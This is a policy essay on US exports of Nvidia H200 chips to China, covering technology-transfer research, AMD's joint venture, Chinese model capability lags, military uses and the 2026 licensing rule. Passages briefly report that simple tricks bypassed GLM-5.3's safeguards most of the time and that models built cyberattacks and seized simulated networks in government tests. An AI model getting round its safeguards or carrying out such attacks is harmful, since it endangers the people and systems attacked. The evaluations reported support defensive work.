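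Both accounts can describe the same deal. A company may sign willingly because the deal is profitable, even though the government has closed every other way into the market. The company also has no reason to consider how the transfer harms other American firms or the United States. *The Costs of Quid Pro Quo* (Prescott, 2015) adds that evidence of the pressure is hard to get. China promised to stop demanding technology transfers when it joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, so the demands became informal, and companies have good reason to keep quiet about them. BMW and other carmakers that arrived after 2001 still entered through 50-50 joint ventures.

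Two groups of economists have tried to measure the effects. In *Quid Pro Quo* (2015), Holmes, McGrattan and Prescott built a model of the world economy around "technology capital", know-how such as a car design that a company can use in several countries at once. Because they couldn't read the contracts, they worked out how much technology China must have demanded for the model to produce the foreign investment that actually took place. They then ran the model without those demands and compared the results.

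They found large gains for China and losses for the countries investing there. By 2010 the policy had left advanced countries with about 5% less technology capital than they would otherwise have had, because companies invest less in inventing when they expect to give up part of an invention. The model also implies that more than half of the technology Chinese firms owned came from foreign firms. That figure is uncertain because other influences on investment in China could have been counted as coerced transfer. Prescott's summary also describes it inconsistently, once as a share of the technology Chinese firms owned and once as a share of the technology foreign firms owned in China.

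The patents they examined are more direct evidence. When a Chinese company and a foreign partner jointly owned a Chinese patent, the partner almost never shared ownership of the same invention abroad. Foreign firms were evidently giving up rights only inside China. That limit protects General Motors from competing with its own designs in Ohio, but a similar limit on AI chips would do little for American security, because the compute that US officials worry about is mostly inside China anyway.

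*Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillovers, and Industrial Quality Upgrading* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2025) uses much more detailed data on Chinese carmakers. It compares the strengths and weaknesses of each joint venture's cars with those of the Chinese partner's own models. If a foreign company is good at engines and poor at interiors, and its partner is too, the partner probably learned from it, because a general improvement in Chinese cars wouldn't produce that pattern.

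The pattern was there, and knowledge seems to have spread through workers who changed jobs and through shared suppliers. But the ownership ties accounted for only 8.3% of the improvement in the partners' models between 2001 and 2014, relative to Chinese models without such ties. *Quid Pro Quo, Knowledge Spillover, and Industrial Quality Upgrades* (Bai, Barwick and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version, instead compared the joint-venture policy with a hypothetical one that let foreign carmakers invest without restrictions. By that comparison, the joint-venture policy raised the quality of the partners' models by 3.8% to 12.7% and their sales by 0.9% to 3.9% between 2007 and 2014.

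These effects are much smaller than "more than half" suggests, though the two studies don't contradict each other. Holmes and colleagues estimated who first owned technology across the whole economy, while Bai and colleagues isolated what a company gained from having a foreign partner. Workers and suppliers also carry knowledge to companies without foreign partners, and Bai and colleagues' comparison with those companies doesn't count that gain. Project Syndicate's *The Myth of China's Forced Technology Transfer* argued in 2018 that people vastly overestimate the policy's impact. For cars, that looks about right for the joint-venture requirement, but not for everything Chinese companies learned from foreign ones.

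The car study also suggests why selling finished chips transfers less know-how. A car plant in Shanghai trains thousands of Chinese workers and suppliers, while the workers who make the H200 are in Taiwan. Nvidia does employ engineers in China, and some leave. Its former China head founded Moore Threads, a Chinese company that designs competing chips, but that was in 2020, long before any H200 was licensed.

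### AMD's joint venture

The closest case in computing began in February 2016, when AMD formed a joint venture with a Chinese company known as THATIC. AMD licensed technology to the venture for server processors using x86, the instruction set on which most server software runs. AMD's *Form 10-Q* (2019), a quarterly report to American regulators, gives the price of the license as $293 million, payable as the venture met milestones, plus royalties. AMD contributed patents in exchange for its shares in the venture, and the Chinese side financed the operations.

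The venture had two companies. AMD owned 51% of one, which handled the core technology, and 30% of the other, which did the higher-level design and sold the chips. TechNode explains the split as a way for AMD to keep control of its technology while China got a processor it could call homegrown. In 2018 the venture produced the Dhyana, which was reportedly almost identical to AMD's EPYC and could be sold only in China (Feldman, 2018).

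A year later, the *Wall Street Journal* published an investigation in which a retired general who had worked on the National Security Council said AMD had handed over "the keys to the kingdom" (Fortune, 2019). AMD replied that it had briefed the Pentagon and the Commerce Department from 2015 and heard no objections, and that Commerce had told it the technology was not restricted (Tom's Hardware, *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*). The *Journal* reported that Pentagon officials had wanted a formal security review and that AMD had refused. The accounts may differ because AMD did not count a request for a review as an objection.

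In June 2019 Washington put THATIC and both venture companies on the Entity List, so American exporters need a licence to supply them and should expect a refusal. The order, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), cites THATIC's majority owner, the supercomputer maker Sugon, which had publicly acknowledged military customers. It contains no allegation that anyone misused AMD's designs. By then AMD had booked $286 million of the $293 million.

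TechNode's writer, a consultant who helps Western companies expand in Asia, thought the controversy over the AMD venture was mostly hype. He argued that no technology really changed hands and that the venture let Sugon keep using AMD's products while telling the government it was buying Chinese ones. He was right that no manufacturing technology changed hands, but his broader claim is hard to reconcile with AMD's own accounts. Later events have also weakened his prediction that China couldn't design such chips itself.

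AMD licensed only one generation of its design to the Chinese company now called Hygon, which has kept developing processors without the later ones. In June 2026 Hygon presented a processor with up to 128 cores and 512 threads, according to *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* (Mujtaba, 2026). AMD's original design had at most 32 cores and two threads per core instead of four, so Hygon must have changed it a lot. *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand* (Li, 2026) reports that the increase came in the first nine months of 2026 and that demand for AI chips contributed to it.

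Nobody outside Hygon can say how much of its progress it owes to AMD. It also had state backing and seven years to hire good engineers. AMD's licence probably gave it a working design to improve and, just as usefully, a processor that ran its customers' existing software. A company that buys finished EPYC processors gets neither the design files nor the right to build the next version.

AMD seems to have made the deal willingly, as Beijing says companies do. It was losing money, and Chinese buyers wanted products they could call domestic. China can therefore extract technology by favoring domestic products in procurement, without an official asking for it.

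### Has Beijing asked Nvidia for technology?

Beijing has had opportunities to ask Nvidia for its technology. China's cyberspace regulator summoned the company in July 2025 over the H20's alleged backdoors and told it to submit "relevant proof materials", according to Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025). Proving that a chip contains no backdoor is very hard without showing the inspector confidential designs or source code. The summons therefore resembles the administrative reviews that the US Trade Representative complained about in 2018.

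There is no public evidence, though, that the regulator asked for designs or that Nvidia provided any. The regulator also had real grounds for concern. American lawmakers had proposed that exported chips report their location. The official statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, cites this proposal and claims by American experts that remote shutdown was already feasible. Nvidia's blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also opposed building kill switches into chips.

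Beijing's conditions on H200 imports in 2026 applied to the buyers. Chinese companies had to say how many chips they wanted and why, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). None of the conditions would require Nvidia to hand over technology, including the pressure to keep most of the chips off the mainland and the proposed quota of Chinese chips.

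The public record on AI chips shows Beijing trying to limit what Chinese companies buy, not trading market access for Nvidia's designs, though secret demands are possible and companies rarely report them. The 600,000 H200s that AsiaOne reported were in Hong Kong, worth $15 billion to $30 billion at $25,000 to $50,000 each, gave Beijing something to bargain with if it wanted those designs. But Nvidia earned only about 2% of its revenue from licensed sales to China, which put it in a far stronger position than AMD had been in 2016.

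### A theft of memory technology

One of the best-documented thefts was from Micron, an American memory-chip maker. In 2016 the Taiwanese manufacturer UMC agreed to develop memory technology for Fujian Jinhua, a new Chinese company with state backing. UMC hired engineers from Micron's Taiwanese subsidiary, who brought confidential files with them. UMC pleaded guilty to trade-secret theft in an American court in 2020 and paid a $60 million fine. Prosecutors also charged Jinhua, but a judge acquitted it in 2024.

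Anyone could buy Micron's memory chips, but the engineers took files because the valuable knowledge was how to make the chips, which can't be learned from a finished chip. The files alone weren't enough to start a factory. Jinhua's plans for mass production stalled after the US government put it on the Entity List in October 2018 and American equipment suppliers withdrew.

Refusing to sell H200s would do very little to prevent a theft like the one from Micron. Employees in Taiwan took Micron's secrets, and employees at an office in California could take Nvidia's. A ban might even encourage theft, since a company that can't buy a good chip has more reason to steal the plans for one.

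### Finished chips compared with other exports

| What a foreign company supplies | What China gains | What it still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finished AI chips | Compute, operating experience and a limited view of the design | Design files and a way to make more |
| A licence to a chip design | A working design that its engineers can adapt | Factories that can make it in quantity |
| Chipmaking machines | Years of production, and practice at raising yields | Good designs, and the ability to build the machines |
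| A joint venture | Trained staff, suppliers and whatever the partner licenses | Whatever the partner holds back, often the newest generation |

The argument that sales transfer technology is weakest for finished chips. An H200 provides the computing power of a single chip until it wears out, and its owners could learn much of what they learn from using it by using other chips.

Chipmaking machines are the most worrying export, because they address what China lacks most. A lithography machine processes wafers for years, and the factory's engineers learn something about yield from every batch. A design licence, which Washington can't take back, matters less while SMIC's low yields and the shortage of high-bandwidth memory hold back production, but it will matter more as those limits ease.

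Liu's worry therefore applies much better to machines and licences than to the H200. A stronger argument against H200 sales is the compute they add. Liu's worry would apply more to chip sales if Beijing offered to admit far more chips on condition that Nvidia license a design or set up production with a Chinese partner. According to Holmes and colleagues' model, Beijing would have good reason to make that offer. The January 2026 licensing policy covers the export of finished chips, so such a deal would need a separate decision.

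## Does more computing change military and economic outcomes?

Extra compute from chip sales helps China only when people there use it to build better AI models, run more copies of them, speed up research, grow the economy or strengthen the military. The link between chips and models has the best evidence, partly because American and British government testers now measure Chinese models regularly. The later steps probably matter more, but nobody has measured them nearly as well.

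### How far behind Chinese models are

The main American tester is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an office of the Commerce Department. It gives many models the same tasks, then estimates an ability score for each model and a difficulty score for each task. The chance that a model solves a task depends on the difference between the two:

**chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))**

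In May 2026, CAISI rated the ability of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model it had tested, at 800 points and that of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at 1,260. Every 400 points on CAISI's scale multiplies the odds of success by ten, so a 460-point difference multiplies them by about 14. On a task that GPT-5.5 solves nine times in ten, DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about four times in ten.

Testers convert these scores into months by finding an American model of similar ability and comparing release dates. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched GPT-5, which was eight months older. GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June, was only six months behind, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Its developer is Zhipu, a Beijing company that calls itself Z.ai abroad. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download and run it.

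The lag is shorter in hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Britain's AI Security Institute put leading open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 for most of 2025. Zhipu's next model, GLM-5.3, can build working attacks on software without human help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) compares it to Anthropic's Mythos Preview.

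| Tester and subject | Chinese model | Similar American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, overall | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 6 months |
| CAISI, hacking | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
| UK AISI, long attacks on a network | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
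| Fasano and colleagues, building attacks | GLM-5.3, August 2026 | Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 4 to 5 months |

Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu, but CAISI also found GLM-5.3 to be the most capable open-weight model at hacking. The model still trails the leaders, though the security firm Irregular found that it completed 3 of 13 complex attacks at least once, a record for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

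Chinese developers report better results for their models than government testers do. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro only about two months behind the best American models. Moonshot's figures put Kimi K3, its July 2026 flagship, ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026). But when UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice on the target. The best American models did so for an average of 20 flaws.

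Headlines about a gap of a few per cent are even less informative. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reported Bloomberg Intelligence's June estimate of 6%, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gave about 3% in October. Many of the best-known tests have become too easy to separate good models. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a school mathematics competition, against 99.5% for Mythos Preview, but 21% against 57% on building attacks.

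Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of 4 to 14 months. In a separate Epoch AI comparison, the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, have trailed by about four months since January 2026. That gap in ability was as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart, so a month of lag can represent different amounts of ability. At the end of November, Ahmed (2026) warned in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* that the lag might grow to nine months. A reasonable estimate of the lag in late 2026 is four to eight months, with the lag in hacking near the bottom of that range.

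### Why a big lead in chips gives a small lead in models

The United States has roughly ten times as much installed compute as China. If American compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year, as the world's has, the United States had as much about 23 months ago as China has now. Chinese models trail American ones by a third of that time or less.

A tenfold lead in chips doesn't give a tenfold lead in ability, partly because models improve slowly with compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that a model's prediction error falls in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.05, so ten times the compute cuts the error by only about 11%. The formula doesn't show how useful the better model would be, because a small cut in error can bring a large gain in what a model can do.

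National totals also don't show how each country uses its chips. American companies need many of theirs to serve customers around the world, while a disproportionate share of China's goes to a few frontier labs.

Another reason is copying through distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a better one. This takes far fewer resources than discovering how to produce those answers. Federal investigators found that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), which published its findings jointly with the Select Committee on the CCP. The committees attribute much of China's apparent progress to this copying. They may be right, but nobody has published a measurement of how many months it saves. If it saves several, better protection of American models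 could preserve the American lead as much as a ban on chip sales.

Chinese companies had access to about 2.5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, counting smuggled and rented chips. Another 300,000 H200s would have added 12%, equal to about one month's growth at the recent rate. The three million in McGuire's example would have more than doubled the total, equal to about eight months' growth. An extra month's growth in compute won't necessarily shorten the lag in models by a month, and the effect would be larger if Beijing gave all the chips to one lab. But the figures support Phillips-Robins's view that the number sold matters a great deal.

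### What Chinese developers say, and what DeepSeek did

Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the embargo on advanced chips. He estimated that Chinese labs needed twice the compute of the best foreign labs because their models and training methods were less efficient, and double that again because they learned less from the same data. In its December 2025 report on its V3.2 model, DeepSeek attributed the model's narrower knowledge of the world to having less compute for training. A month later Justin Lin, who led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could put a huge amount into research on the next generation.

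A lab that has fallen behind has an obvious reason to blame its chips, but Liang's remark about inefficiency was unflattering to DeepSeek, and the three complaints are consistent with the high prices that Chinese buyers pay.

DeepSeek is also the standard example of how little compute a good lab needs. It trained its V3 model on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, which have slow links between chips. The final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour. These figures exclude salaries and all earlier experiments. The design saved a lot of computation by using only 37 billion of the model's 671 billion weights for each token, and the chips did most of the arithmetic in 8 bits instead of 16. When DeepSeek followed V3 with a reasoning model, R1, in January 2025, investors decided the world might need fewer chips, and Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion of market value in a day.

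A lab with more chips can use the same savings. An H800 calculates as fast as an H200, so a fleet like Colossus in mid-2025 could do the arithmetic of DeepSeek's training run in about ten hours, not counting the time lost passing data between so many chips. Colossus could do it 135 times in the 57 days that the run would have taken DeepSeek.

Whether efficiency gains weaken a chip ban depends on the ban's purpose. If the aim is to keep China from building a model with a particular capability, such as hacking banks, each gain reduces the number of chips China needs, and the ban will fail sooner. If the aim is to stay ahead, both sides can use the gains, and the side with more chips benefits more. Efficiency also makes AI cheaper, so people use more of it. In February 2025 Reuters reported that Chinese companies were ordering more of Nvidia's H20 chips because DeepSeek's models had become so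 popular, whereas a month earlier investors had expected demand to fall.

### More copies, faster research and a bigger economy

A country with more chips can run more copies of a model. DeepSeek reported that on one day in late February 2025 it ran its whole service on an average of about 1,800 H800s and produced 168 billion tokens. That is roughly 1,070 tokens a second from each chip, or enough for 54 agents each writing 20 tokens a second continuously. At the same rate, 100,000 chips could run more than five million agents. The number would be much lower today, because Kimi K3 has four times as many weights as DeepSeek's V3 and agents read far more than they write, but it would still be a large workforce from a cluster that Washington could license quickly.

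The evidence that compute speeds up AI research is good but indirect. Labs use a lot of compute to find out what works. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that most of the compute OpenAI paid for in 2024 went to research and development, and that only a small part of that R&D compute went to the final training runs of released models. Lin's complaint illustrates how a lab short of compute puts customers before experiments, because customers bring in money sooner. If models increasingly do the research, a lab will need chips to run them as well as their experiments, so a shortage will slow its research more.

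The economic effect is much less certain. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries have gained more from spreading technologies such as electricity through the whole economy than from inventing them first. If he is right, a six-month lead in the best model may be worth less than factories and offices that use a slightly older one well. Beijing seems to agree, since in August 2025 the State Council set a target of over 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. According to Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, Chinese developers are competing on measures other than who has the best model, partly because they lack chips and partly because Beijing wants them to. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, describes China as especially strong in AI for robots and manufacturing.

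A country that is good at using AI loses more when it can't run enough of it, which makes access to advanced chips more valuable. But a factory robot or an office assistant can often use a small model on a cheap chip, which Huawei can supply.

China can also win foreign users without many chips, by letting them run its models on their own hardware. The House committees found that American companies are adopting Chinese open-weight models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the best. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) warns that the American strategy of relying on frontier models may be losing ground to them. On tasks that Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro both always solved, UK AISI paid $12.50 a task for Opus and 28 cents for DeepSeek, though subsidies may account for some of the difference. An American ban on selling chips to China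 does not stop American companies from downloading DeepSeek's model.

### What an army needs chips for

In CFR's discussion of the H200, Michael Horowitz pointed to research showing that China's military wants Nvidia chips. Public purchase records support him, though the quantities are tiny. In *Silicon Twist*, a Georgetown University report, Fedasiuk, Elmgren and Lu (2022) examined 24 contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies awarded in 2020. They identified 97 AI chips, nearly all of American design, which would fit in about a dozen servers. The military doesn't publish its secret purchases, so 97 is a minimum, but the records show that it preferred American chips when it could choose.

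Reuters reported in October 2025 that a dozen Chinese military tenders that year had mentioned DeepSeek's models, and that Chinese military researchers were still using Nvidia's A100 chips. Nvidia replied that small numbers of old, second-hand chips gave the military nothing new. Reuters also cited a claim by researchers at Xi'an Technological University that a DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Tenders and research papers show what the Chinese military and its suppliers want, but they don't show whether the systems work in a war.

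In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported on a White House memo that accused Alibaba of helping the Chinese military with operations against targets in the United States. According to the memo, Alibaba gave the Chinese government and military access to customer data, and its staff told them about newly discovered software flaws. Alibaba and the Chinese embassy rejected the claims. The newspaper couldn't verify them, and the White House has not published the intelligence behind them. Six months later, Commerce Department records showed approval for Alibaba to buy 75,000 H200s, so either the department doubted the memo or it didn't think more chips would make much difference.

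It might have been right about the chips. Once a model exists, running it for a military purpose usually takes very few:

- **Guiding a drone or sorting satellite images** takes anything from one small chip to a few servers.
- **Planning for a headquarters** takes perhaps one eight-chip server for a model of DeepSeek's size.
- **Attacking a computer network** is also cheap. UK AISI estimated that an attempt on its simulated company network with GLM-5.2 cost $46.
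- **Reading a country's messages** takes more. If 100 billion messages a day average 50 tokens each, a service as efficient as DeepSeek's in 2025 would need very roughly 15,000 H800s just to read them.

If a country already has more than a million AI chips, an export ban cannot stop its government from finding 15,000 of them. Beijing can supply the military first, and civilian companies would then bear nearly all of the shortage.

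Large numbers of chips matter for training a model and for making up for a weaker one through repeated attempts. In the British and American tests, Kimi K3 took over the simulated network in 1 attempt out of 10, while one of the best American models did so in 6 out of 10. If attempts are independent, Kimi K3 needs 22 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, and the American model needs 3. At $46 each, 22 attempts cost about $1,000, a trivial sum for an intelligence agency. However, the test network had no defenders, and those of a real network might raise the alarm after the first failure. Extra attempts also don't help much when a model never succeeds, as with the 41 browser flaws.

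Attackers outside the military also benefit. According to public reports cited by the House committees, someone used a Chinese hacking tool that ran on a DeepSeek model to break into several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. Chip controls could have prevented this only by delaying the model.

### Electricity, talent and time

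China generates more than twice as much electricity as the United States, and its universities train a large share of the world's AI researchers. McGuire puts it level with or ahead of the United States in everything except chips. These strengths make each imported chip more valuable to China, because chips, electricity and talent mostly complement each other. An H200 can be running within weeks in a country with spare electricity and good engineers, but may go unused in a country short of both. This weakens the argument, which some people make, that chips can't be decisive because China is strong in the other inputs. Talent is a partial exception, because good engineers can also reduce the number of chips they need, as DeepSeek's did.

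Huang was right that a lack of electricity isn't what holds China back. Ten million H200s, at 1.4 kilowatts each, would need 14 gigawatts, a little over 1% of what China generates. But electricity can't replace chips that China doesn't have.

More chips would also change little if China had computing capacity to spare, as ITIF held in 2025, but Huawei's backlog counts against that.

A better objection is that the chips may take effect too late to matter. The US government made H200 sales to China possible in January 2026, and the first deliveries came in about August. A lab has to install the chips, spend months training a model and find uses for it, and companies can take years to reorganise their work around a new technology. An army also has to test the model and train its officers to use it. Chips sold in late 2026 could hardly affect a war over Taiwan in 2027, except perhaps through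 hacking. The economic effects may not appear until the early 2030s, when Huawei may have plenty of memory for its own AI chips and China may no longer need American ones.

Chip sales matter most if something decisive happens in the next two to four years. They should therefore worry people who expect AI to speed up AI research soon much more than people who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did.

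### Does a lead buy caution?

Some supporters of export controls argue that a country with a comfortable lead can slow down, test its models and fix problems before release. Their opponents reply that denying chips to a rival makes it more hostile and more determined to catch up. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) describes a simple model that can include both effects.

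In this model, two teams race to build a powerful AI. Each chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI works without a disaster. More safety means slower progress, and one team starts with a lead of Δ. A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1. If its rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, or how much the team minds losing. If there is a disaster, both get 0.

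If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can just overtake it by choosing s − Δ, and can expect to get s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. Overtaking pays when

s − Δ > (1 − e) × s, or s > Δ ÷ e.

In the model, the leader can choose a safety level of up to Δ ÷ e, the lead divided by enmity, without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, that limit is 0.4. If a chip ban raises the lead to 0.3, the limit rises to 0.6. But if the ban also raises enmity to 0.75, the limit is still 0.4 and the ban has not increased safety. Nobody can put real numbers on either quantity, but the model shows why someone can accept that controls widen the lead and still doubt that they make AI safer.

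Anthropic's handling of Mythos Preview is the best evidence that a lead can give a developer time to be cautious. The company first gave the model only to trusted defenders because it was so good at building cyberattacks. They used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and had four or five months before GLM-5.3 arrived. Fasano and colleagues found that simple tricks got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time, so the head start was useful. UK AISI also describes the lag as time for defenders to prepare.

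However, a national lead gives a company extra time only if its domestic competitors are not close behind. UK AISI found the same kind of jump in hacking ability in GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview in the same month. An American lab that pauses for six months may stay ahead of Zhipu but fall behind OpenAI or Google. China has many competing developers too. *Red Lines* (2026), a CNAS report, counts at least seven with formidable models.

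A lab that is behind can still be cautious. Zhipu delayed releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short and the safeguards turned out to be weak, but a lab that cared only about catching up wouldn't have waited.

The evidence that chip controls speed up the race is thin. Beijing wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, and companies in both countries would be competing hard anyway. Associated Press' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) describes the two countries racing on even as they voice concern about the risks. A plausible but unproven worry is that a shortage of chips encourages Chinese labs to release their model weights, which nobody can withdraw once they are public. A lab without enough chips to serve the world can still become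 famous by letting others run its model. With more chips, it might keep the weights and charge for access. The House committees see open release as a deliberate state strategy to make other countries dependent, in which case more chips wouldn't end it. They also report that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to its best models.

The chip controls have not made cooperation between the United States and China impossible. While they were in force, American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks, and that November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But Chinese officials used the Geneva meeting to complain about American restrictions, and the agreement on nuclear weapons did not stop either side from doing anything it wanted to do. A deal to limit the most powerful models would be much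 harder to reach, and a government has little reason to sign one if it thinks its rival is using safety as an excuse to hold it back. On the other hand, Washington might get more concessions from Beijing by offering chips in exchange than by selling them for cash.

### Taiwan's factories

Nearly all advanced American AI chips depend on factories in Taiwan. If a blockade cut them off, the United States would lose most of its new compute, while China would keep what SMIC makes. In 2026 the United States added about 21 times as much compute as China made. Without Taiwan, the two countries might add about the same amount, or China might add more.

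The more effectively a ban keeps advanced chips out of China, the less China would lose if Taiwan's chip production stopped. If China imported a million H200s a year, losing them would cut the computing power it adds each year by about 43%. If it imported none, it would lose almost nothing, while the United States would still lose a great deal. This is the strongest version of the argument that denying chips to China makes Taiwan less safe.

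Losing access to Taiwanese chips would be only one of many ways a war over Taiwan would hurt China. A war would also disrupt China's trade and risk a fight with a nuclear power, and the United States would keep the chips it had already installed. China's claim to Taiwan is decades older than the AI industry. Beijing couldn't expect to capture Taiwan's chip factories in working order, since they depend on foreign machines, materials and engineers. There is no public evidence that chip controls have changed China's plans for Taiwan in either direction. Building more factories outside Taiwan would reduce the danger whether or not Washington sells chips to China, but those factories would have to package the chips as well as make them.

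## Export policies and how they fare against China's practices

New chip factories take years to build, but export rules can change within days, as the November rule on overseas rental did. American officials can decide which chips to license, how many, to whom and on what terms, but not how many Beijing admits, how much money it gives Huawei or how hard smugglers try. An export policy should therefore be judged by how it works while all four practices continue.

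### Licensed sales under the January 2026 rule

Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the rule that controlled sales of the H200 would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The conditions are in the rule itself. To get case-by-case review, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires an exporter to certify, with evidence, that:

- its exports of that model to China and Macau won't exceed half of what American customers have received since the model went on sale, measured in TPP;
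- the exports won't delay American orders or use factory capacity that American customers need;
- an American laboratory with no stake in the deal will test a sample from every shipment;
- the chips aren't for military users, and the buyer will keep such users from reaching them over a network;
- the buyer has named any remote customers it plans to serve from China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

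A buyer that rents out the chips must also promise to get BIS's approval before passing models trained on them to anyone not named in the licence.

CNAS's *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026) works out how many chips the volume limit allows. Nvidia had sold about 2 million H200s by January, some 85% of them to American customers:

2,000,000 × 0.85 × 0.5 = 850,000

AMD's MI325X brings the total to almost 900,000 H200-equivalents, or 2.3 million if Washington also licensed every other chip that newly qualifies. CNAS described 900,000 as over twice what Chinese factories would make in 2026. That comparison is outdated because Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output alone is about as large as the limit, though a quota of that size is still large.

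The quota will hardly grow, because American buyers have mostly moved on to newer chips. This is a strength of the rule, since American compute keeps growing. The danger is that a later administration applies the same formula to newer chips. If China could buy half as much of every model as Americans do, the ratio of compute added in America to compute added in China would fall to at most 2 to 1, even before counting Huawei's chips.

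According to licensing records that Brian Mast published, BIS approved at least 300,000 AMD chips. CNAS estimates that AMD had sold MI325Xs equal to about 97,000 H200s worldwide, which would put AMD's limit at around 41,000. If the approved chips were all MI325Xs and CNAS did not underestimate AMD's sales, BIS approved at least seven times the limit, though an exporter can hold a licence for more chips than it ships. CNAS had warned in January that the rule was more a statement of current policy than a hard constraint, because the administration could approve exports above the threshold whenever it liked.

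The buyer checks are weaker than the volume limit. A laboratory can confirm that a chip is an H200, but the risk comes after the chip reaches China, where companies can transfer it to other owners and BIS can't readily inspect. The rule also relies on companies such as Alibaba to screen their customers and report them to a foreign government, even against the Communist Party's wishes. CNAS calls this unrealistic because Chinese law requires companies to help the military and security services. It also cites research from a Georgetown University centre, which found that nearly three-quarters of the organisations that had won several AI contracts from the Chinese military were civilian firms that reported no state ownership. A list of military bodies would therefore miss most of them.

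An exporter would find it hard to certify in good faith that it meets the supply condition. TSMC's chief executive had said that advanced capacity was "about three times short" of demand, according to CNAS. SK Hynix, the largest maker of high-bandwidth memory, had sold all its 2026 output, and Micron could fill only half to two-thirds of its main customers' orders. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2026) raised the memory shortage with Lutnick the day before the rule took effect. The condition also protects only American buyers, so H200 sales to China can still leave fewer chips for buyers in countries such as South Korea and Britain.

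The rule does not address subsidies or Beijing's control of purchases, and Beijing kept out most of the chips that Washington approved.

### Why the 25% charge is an import tariff

The US Constitution forbids any "Tax or Duty" on goods exported from a state, so the US government couldn't tax H200s as they left for China. Instead, it taxes them when they arrive in the US from Taiwan for the laboratory test that the licence requires. The Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026) bases this tax on Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets a president restrict imports that threaten national security.

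The tariff looks like a disguised export tax. Global Trade Alert, which tracks trade restrictions, notes that the same chips are exempt if they stay in American data centres, and that the United States has no H200 factory to protect. EY's *US Section 232 proclamation imposes 25% tariff on certain semiconductors* (2026) adds that importers can't claim drawback, the refund customs normally gives on re-exported goods.

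A 1976 precedent helps the government: the Supreme Court let a president charge fees on imported oil under the same section. But in 1998 the court struck down a harbour tax as it applied to exported cargo, because it was a tax and not a fair charge for services.

Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, also objects that the charge violates the Export Control Reform Act, which bars any fee "in connection with the submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Officials can answer that the president set the tariff under a different law, but this works only if a court accepts the charge as a true import duty, which is the weakest part of the government's case. The Congressional Research Service examines the tariff power, the export-control law and the constitutional ban.

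The dispute may never reach court. Nvidia pays the tariff but wants the licences, so it has little reason to sue. According to Lawfare, rival chipmakers, cloud companies, AI developers, American customers whose orders are late and perhaps some states could sue instead.

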